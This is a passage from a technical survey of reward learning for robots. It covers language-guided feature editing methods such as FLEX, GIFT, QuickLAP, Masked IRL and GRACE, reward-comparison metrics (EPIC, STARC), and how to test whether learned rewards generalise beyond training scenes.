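The researchers then ran five-stage sequences with a simulated Franka arm. Besides the coffee task, the arm carried a lit candle past tissues and paper towels, and a bowling ball past a wineglass and a plate. After each correction, they tested the feature list on all five stages. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods needed more corrections and performed worse as irrelevant features accumulated. The researchers had designed the stages so that each edit would be needed at some point, so the test doesn't measure how often people would need each one in daily use.

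Twelve participants, five new to robots, then typed their own corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and the method that masks an exhaustive list. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the masking method, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = 0.031). Participants watched the motions in simulation because some competing methods moved the arm erratically. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

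However, the researchers assigned the preferences instead of using the participants' own. They showed a goal motion next to the robot's current one, so participants only had to describe a difference they could see. Each preference was also one that a language model could easily guess, such as keeping a flame away from paper.

### Objects the robot has never seen

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) extends features to new objects without rewriting them. It keeps the features and their weights fixed and changes the inputs to the features. A language model compares demonstrations with paths that the person did not prefer and summarises the intent, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the model determines whether it plays the same role as an object from the training scenes. If someone has taught the robot to pack a paintbrush, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush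 and a toothbrush counts as irrelevant. The reward learned for the paintbrush then applies to the clay without retraining.

Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better at predicting which of two trajectories the person would prefer than methods that matched objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and by 7% on the other two. It also beat a version in which the language model matched objects without being given the intent. But the model may infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and Amin and colleagues do not yet have a way for the robot to detect this. FLEX has the same problem whenever it generalises, although with FLEX the person can object to the next motion.

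### "Even further away"

Some corrections are about how much an existing feature matters. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop" when the laptop is already on the feature list, FLEX adds no feature and ignores what the sentence implies about that feature's weight.

QuickLAP, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, does the opposite. It keeps the features fixed and uses language to change their weights. The person pushes the robot and speaks at the same time. One request to a language model identifies the features that the sentence concerns, and another estimates how far each weight should move and how certain that estimate is. The new weight of feature i is

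wᵢ′ = wᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1)

Here ΔΦᵢ is the change that the push causes in feature i, μᵢ is the weight change that the sentence suggests, and σᵢ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion. Λᵢ is low for features that the sentence is about and high for all others.

Suppose a push increases the distance to the laptop by 0.5, the sentence suggests raising the weight on that distance by 2, and Λ is 1. If the suggestion is precise, with σ² = 0.1, the weight rises by 1.86. If it is vague, with σ² = 10, the weight rises by 0.64, close to the 0.5 that the push alone would have produced. If the push also happens to change the arm's height by 0.5 and the sentence does not concern height, a Λ of 100 limits the change in the height weight to about 0.005. Language can thus prevent the side effects that the rationality parameter was introduced to detect.

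In a driving simulator with a traffic cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's learned weights had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.59 for learning from pushes alone and 0.30 when language only selected which weights to change. Fifteen non-experts using a steering wheel also preferred QuickLAP to learning from pushes alone (p = 0.022).

Raising the weight does not always satisfy a request to stay "even further away", though. If the laptop feature is max(0, 0.4 − distance), a robot that already stays 0.4 metres away incurs no penalty, so raising the weight changes nothing. The 0.4-metre margin in the code has to increase instead. A robot that can edit both features and weights would have to check which of the two is limiting its behaviour.

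### Telling a network what to ignore

A person may also know what a feature depends on without being able to describe its exact form. In such cases, Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues that uses language to mark the relevant inputs, leaves the function to a neural network. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, had already used language to hide irrelevant parts of the state from robots that learn by imitation. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

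L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

The mask mⱼ is 1 if input j is relevant to the instruction and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to input j.

The network also takes the instruction as an input, so it can learn many people's preferences at once. Hwang and colleagues used 19 inputs and five features, such as the mug's orientation and its distance from the person's face. Each feature could be desirable, undesirable or irrelevant, which gives 242 possible preferences. Masked IRL predicted choices up to 15% better than a network that received the instruction without a mask. Deleting the irrelevant inputs required up to 33% more demonstrations to reach the same performance.

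Real instructions are often vague. When someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers which object the person was avoiding. Its interpretations included the right one 76.4% of the time. The table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask keeps.

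| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With clear instructions, the only mistakes were keeping irrelevant inputs, which leaves the network with unnecessary freedom but removes no relevant information. Clarification raised precision but slightly lowered recall, presumably because a wrong guess about the object hides the right one. Masking and clarification together improved predictions for unseen preferences by 21.4%. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. Each preference in this test also involved only one feature.

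For a test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Trajectories chosen using the reward learned with the language model's masks lost 44.8% less true reward than those chosen using the reward from the network without masks. With perfect masks, they lost 59.4% less.

### Evolving the whole reward program

The methods above add or select parts of a reward, but language models can also write the entire function. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a line of work that began with Eureka, in which a language model improves reward code using summaries of training results. Eureka needs the true reward to evaluate its programs, but in IRL the true reward is unknown.

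GRACE, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, judges them against demonstrations instead. The first version appeared in 2025. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes an initial set of reward programs in Python.
2. GRACE scores each program and picks parents for the next generation, favouring those with high scores.
3. The language model receives a parent's code, some of the states it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes an improved version.
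4. GRACE keeps the best programs and repeats steps 2 and 3, typically for 100 generations.
5. If necessary, it trains an agent on the best program, adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples and continues the search.

The score, called fitness, is the objective that Fu and colleagues used to train AIRL's discriminator:

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

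where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)). Suppose the policy π gives every action a probability of 0.5. A program that returns 0 everywhere then has a fitness of −1.50, while one that returns 2 for expert states and −2 for negative ones has a fitness of −0.31. AIRL can follow the gradient of this objective, but code has no weights to adjust gradually, so GRACE needs an evolutionary search.

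The search can discover features that no one listed in advance. BabyAI is a set of grid puzzles with instructions such as "go to a red ball". An early program counted any position next to the target as success. A later program read the agent's direction from the raw state and required the agent to face the target.

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on four simulated walking robots. The table gives the average true reward per run, with two language models writing GRACE's code.

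| Robot | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 | 2,212 |
| Walker | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 | 2,675 |
| Ant | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 | 6,239 |
| Humanoid | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 | 6,455 |

With 10 demonstrations, GRACE clearly beat GAIL on every robot except Hopper, where its lead was about the size of the variation between runs. With 200 demonstrations, the adversarial methods did about as well as GRACE on Hopper and Walker, and better on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models process Humanoid's long lists of numbers poorly. Producing each reward took about 2,000 language model calls.

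On BabyAI, GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. The success rates below are for a selection of the 20 levels. "Multi-task" means a single reward for many levels.

| Level | GRACE | GAIL | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door, given its location | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
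| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

GRACE sometimes did better than the true reward because its programs also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the target, while the true reward arrived only at the end. The three new levels are the most informative, because the language model cannot have seen them in public code. Two were too hard even for agents trained on the true reward, so little can be learned from them about GRACE. On the third, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward, even though GRACE's programs separated expert from negative states perfectly on all 20 levels.

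That separation is an easier test than it appears. In BabyAI, only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as a positive example, so the programs had to recognise a finished task. A preference about how to get there, such as carrying the coffee around the laptop, would not show in the last state. This may also explain why GRACE often ignored the order in which the agent was supposed to open two doors. On the colour-sorting level, some programs checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both objects but not where it had dropped them. Someone has to notice such errors before fixing them, which Sapora and colleagues say is easy with a suitable negative example.

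The third test used AndroidWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a phone. GRACE learned rewards for setting a timer, starting a stopwatch and pausing one, using 8 to 12 human demonstrations of each. It again separated the positive and negative examples perfectly, although the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. The timer program awards 0.2 for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit and 100 for the complete time. It counts the correct time as success even if nobody has started the timer, which suits a task that ends with entering the time but not a person who needs the timer to run.

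GRACE received no description of the environment or what counts as success, but the timer program received the user's instruction and extracted the requested time from it. Inferring the goal from the demonstrations alone would be harder.

### Unusual preferences and missing measurements

Suppose a person keeps an old notebook next to her laptop and cares only about the notebook. Her demonstrations avoid both objects, and a language model that compares the demonstrations with the robot's path will probably propose a feature for the laptop. That feature explains the demonstrations, so ALGAE stops adding features. The mistake becomes apparent when she moves the notebook. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants, and the FLEX paper reports the same weakness for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

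Saying "keep the coffee away from my notebook" should help, because it specifies which object matters. But the language model still has to infer the reason before it can generalise. It might extend the rule to all paper, even though the person would let the robot carry coffee over a newspaper. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), the language model can ask the person when it is uncertain about her preference. This helps when preferences are hard to infer, but not when the model is confident in a wrong inference.

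Language also makes it easy to name unrecorded quantities, such as "my favourite mug" or "a full cup". FLEX's prompts forbid code that uses properties missing from the scene description, so the language model can only use a substitute, such as the position where the mug usually stands. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting reward programs call pretrained image recognisers. A program could then check from a camera image whether the cup is full, if the recogniser can tell a full cup from an empty one.

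## Testing whether the missing preference was recovered

The notebook's owner discovers the robot's mistake only by moving the notebook. A wrong feature can reproduce every demonstration, so a good test of a learned reward includes deliberate changes like this one.

### Two routes past a laptop

Suppose a robot carrying coffee across a room can pass a table on the left or the right, and there is a laptop on one side. Carrying coffee over the laptop reduces the laptop owner's reward by one unit, and the other route does not affect it. In every training room the laptop is on the left, so she always demonstrates the right-hand route.

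Suppose one learner learns "avoid the laptop" and another learns "keep right", a reward of −1 for the left-hand route wherever the laptop is. Both choose the right-hand route in every training room, and neither loses any reward. More demonstrations in these rooms would fit both rewards equally well.

If the laptop is on the right in half of the test rooms, "keep right" sends the coffee over it in those rooms and loses one unit each time. Its average loss is then 0.5, the same as the expected loss of a robot that tosses a coin in each room.

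*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Those agents were trained with the true reward, so the fault lay in their policies. To test a learned reward, the program therefore has to plan afresh in the new room, because reusing an old policy would mix up failures of the policy with failures of the reward.

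### What the usual measures detect

Besides the expected value difference, which is the loss just calculated, researchers use three other measures. Bobu and colleagues used all of them, in some form, to evaluate feature traces:

- Reward error after rescaling. The program shifts and stretches the true and learned rewards so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the test states, then averages the squared differences.
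- Likelihood of held-out optimal trajectories. The program finds the best trajectories under the true reward and computes how probable the maximum entropy model makes them under the learned one.
- Feature error. The program compares the learned feature with the known one, state by state. Dividing by the error of an untrained network gives a scale on which 1 means that nothing was learned.

For "keep right", the four measures give these results (the feature error is the plain average of squared differences):

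| Measure | Training rooms | Test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value difference | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward error after rescaling | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average probability of the best route | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Feature error | 0 | 0.5 |

The correct reward also gives the best route a probability of 0.73, so "keep right" scores as well as the correct reward on every measure in the training rooms. The choice of rooms matters more here than the choice of measure. The test environment also mattered in the highway tests of Levine and colleagues, where GPIRL's advantage appeared mainly in new traffic.

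In less simple cases the measures can disagree. The expected value difference depends only on what the best policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that reverses the order of B and C. The agent goes to A and loses nothing, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three. A correct reward can also look bad if the planner fails to optimise it.

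Reward error is measured over every test state, including many that no sensible path would visit. It is also sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the true reward is −1 over the laptop and 0 elsewhere, and a learned reward is identical except for a value of −9 in one remote state. After rescaling, the other states over the laptop have a learned value of 0.89 instead of 0, although the learned reward was wrong in only one state before rescaling.

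The likelihood depends on β, the assumed consistency of human behavior, so Bobu and colleagues fitted a separate β for each learned reward before comparing the rewards. Without a true reward, a researcher can still compute the likelihood of held-out human demonstrations, but these may have the same gaps as the training data. If someone concentrates on keeping the cup upright and neglects the laptop, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, her held-out demonstrations probably neglect it too.

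Of the four measures, only feature error can distinguish a wrong feature from a wrong weight, but computing it requires a formula for the feature the learner was supposed to find.

### EPIC: comparing rewards without planning

Subtracting the learned reward from the true one can exaggerate a harmless error and understate a dangerous one. If the true reward is −1 over the laptop and 0 elsewhere, a learned reward of −100 over the laptop differs by 99 but leads to the same choices. A learned reward of +0.01 over the laptop differs by only 1.01 but attracts the robot to it.

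Rescaling fixes this but leaves another harmless difference, called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, so the choice of actions doesn't affect their sum. The second network in Fu and colleagues' adversarial method learns such a term, so the full reward can differ greatly from the true one.

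Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes both differences. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The program draws the states S and S′ and the action A at random. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, the first term falls by 1 and −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, so the change disappears. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution:

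EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the two-route example, if the laptop is on the right in a fraction p of the rooms covered, the distance between "avoid the laptop" and "keep right" is √p. It is 0.71 when p is one half, 0.1 when p is 1%, and 0 when only the training rooms are covered.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. The true reward lost by acting on the learned reward is at most

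16K‖R‖₂ · EPIC / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution, and if they make transitions that it leaves out, there is no guarantee. The bound holds for any effects of actions, but it is loose. With K = 10, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.95, it is 3,200 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 40, so the bound adds nothing unless the distance is below 0.0125.

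In practice EPIC can still rank rewards usefully. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in a maze and measured their distances from the true reward using transitions from random actions. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards, first in the original maze and again after moving the wall. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, training maze | Return, wall moved |
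|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL trains a policy alongside each reward it learns. In the training maze, these policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed in the same maze. This is direct evidence that a policy can imitate well even when the reward learned with it is poor.

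Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to produce a misleadingly small distance from the true reward. The two rewards are equal everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where Mirage gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random actions rarely lead there, so the distance is tiny when the data comes from random actions alone. When they mixed in an expert's actions, the data included the spot and the distance rose to 0.397.

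### STARC: a guarantee in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. EPIC's bound also depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), has three steps:

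1. Standardise each reward. One way is to pick any fixed policy π, such as random actions, and compute c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where V is the value of a state under π and S′ is drawn from the real effects of the action.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example as the length of their difference.

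Two reward functions can also differ harmlessly when they assign different rewards to an action's possible outcomes but give the action the same average reward. Averaging over the real effects of actions removes this difference.

A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and the reverse is also true. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

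J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for some pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions.

Among 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. With a simulated arm, the program had to estimate the distance from samples. It estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its exact opposite. Such estimates can rank rewards, but their absolute values mean little.

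These guarantees apply only to the environment used in the calculation. In the training rooms, the STARC distance between "avoid the laptop" and "keep right" is correctly 0, because both rewards rank every policy there identically. Comparing them in other rooms requires computing the distance in those rooms. Both distances also need the true reward. When it is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. But methods trained in the same rooms might all learn "keep right".

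### Accurate predictions, useless rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines how often a learned reward passes ordinary tests but fails when a robot acts on it. The researchers trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons between trajectories in each of three tasks: touching a target with a simple arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The inputs contained everything the true reward depended on. They then trained a policy on each learned reward.

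| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful one, so the problem was in the learned reward, not the policies. In the target task, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data and spinning made the speed very high. In the feeding task, most spoons in the data approached from in front of the face, so the network learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth rather than the distance. As a result, the robot carried the food past the mouth and behind the head.

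Removing distractor features improved performance on the target task almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help on the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant input. When the training comparisons contained errors, some rewards that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5%.

The scratching task bears most directly on missing features. Success requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous contact and not pressing too hard. The network received all the necessary measurements but never learned to combine them, even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect comparisons. When Tien and colleagues added one feature, "scratched", performance rose sharply.

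The networks' ranking by EPIC distance depended on the data used to compute the distance. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one over the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away over the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

IRL has some protection against rewarding spinning arms, because in every round it plans and lowers the reward for planned behaviour that doesn't appear in the demonstrations, a step missing from learning on a fixed set of comparisons. But planning in the training rooms would not correct "keep right", because plans based on that rule match the demonstrations there perfectly.

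### Large cubes and red cubes

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how colour coincided with size. They simulated a robot that should always handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. At test time they swapped the colours.

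Their method, ReCouPLe, also receives a reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's feature space. ReCouPLe then splits each trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to account for the choice and keeps the remainder nearly equal for the two trajectories, so that colour cannot account for the choice instead.

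The table shows the percentage of comparisons each reward predicted correctly after the swap, with camera images as input. Before the swap, every percentage was at least 83%.

| Reward network | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Shared by all tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Shared, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

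The 5.3% score means that the network almost always chose by colour, since guessing would score near 50%. Sharing one network across tasks helped even without reasons, because no single colour marked the larger cube in all four. Adding reasons produced most of the remaining improvement. Reasons helped less when the network received numbers instead of images, and in the pulling task they reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 86.0%. In a separate two-task test with numerical inputs, accuracy on picking reached 78.3% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, compared with 54.0% for a single-task network without reasons.

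However, the simulated person always gave the correct reason, and the task description mentioned "the larger cube". The experiment shows that a network can use a feature someone has named, but it does not test whether the network or the person can work out which feature to name.

### Withholding a known feature

In most experiments on missing features, researchers define a true reward, remove one of its features from the learner's list and check whether the method restores it, as in Bobu and colleagues' robot tasks.

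In this design, the researchers know the right answer, so they can measure exactly how close each method comes, compare methods on equal terms and include distractors. A method that cannot recover a withheld laptop feature is unlikely to recover anything subtler. Success also shows that the method can represent such features.

Researchers can withhold a feature only if they can write it as a formula over the recorded state. This excludes unrecorded quantities and preferences that nobody knows how to compute, which are the cases where learning the missing feature would help most. The same few features (height above the table, distance to a laptop, distance to a person) also recur across papers, so methods may have become well adapted to them, and a language model may have read about them.

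Knowing the missing feature in advance also affects the rest of the experiment. Bobu and colleagues' experts chose where to start their traces to suit each feature. ALGAE's experiments used the true features to decide when to stop adding more. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the researchers assigned preferences to the participants who tested FLEX. These experiments therefore mostly test how well the teaching works, not whether anyone would notice that a feature is missing or know when the robot has learned it.

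Finally, the rest of the feature list is usually perfect in these tests. The advantage of Bobu and colleagues' method over deep IRL became unreliable once novices had taught every feature. A real robot's list probably has several missing features and several flawed ones.

### More informative tests

A researcher can list everything that stayed constant or varied together in training, then build test rooms that change one of these things at a time. The researcher should report results separately for each kind of room. If the laptop moves in only 5% of the test rooms, "keep right" has an average loss of 0.05, which looks excellent, but its loss is 1 in the rooms where the laptop moves.

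Researchers can also test the reward without a numerical right answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a paper on language models, states the principle of causal invariance, which is that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as answer length, should not change the reward.

For the coffee robot, a researcher can move the laptop while keeping the path fixed, which should change the score. Moving the robot, the path and the laptop together by a metre should leave the score unchanged. The owner only has to confirm which changes are irrelevant to her. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also adds altered comparisons to the training data. When training includes them, the test should use a different kind of alteration, or the network may pass only because it was trained on similar examples.

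Another useful test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it in a rearranged room, and show the person how the policy behaves. Anyone who saw the robot arm spinning in Tien and colleagues' experiment would have known that the reward was wrong, however accurate it was on held-out comparisons.

To study preferences that nobody has written down, researchers would have to let participants bring their own. Each participant could teach the robot without telling the researchers what the preference is, then choose between pairs of paths in rooms that someone else had rearranged. Repeating some of the questions would show how consistent her choices are. If a participant makes the same choice again 85% of the time, a reward that predicts 80% of her choices is doing well. Asking more questions would make the accuracy estimate more precise, since an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about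 9 percentage points with 20 choices and 4 points with 100.

Participants should also judge paths in other people's rooms. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines how a reward model can go wrong when users' objectives are entangled with the data they provide, as can happen when the same person writes a question and picks the better answer. Similarly, a household robot might learn to avoid low tables if families with small children tended to have them and also disliked hot drinks nearby.

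Some tests should be impossible to solve with the inputs the method is given. Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the reward network in a version of the feeding task, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food either, so only the reward needed that information. A method should get credit for reporting that its inputs are inadequate in such a test, and lose credit for reporting this when nothing is missing.
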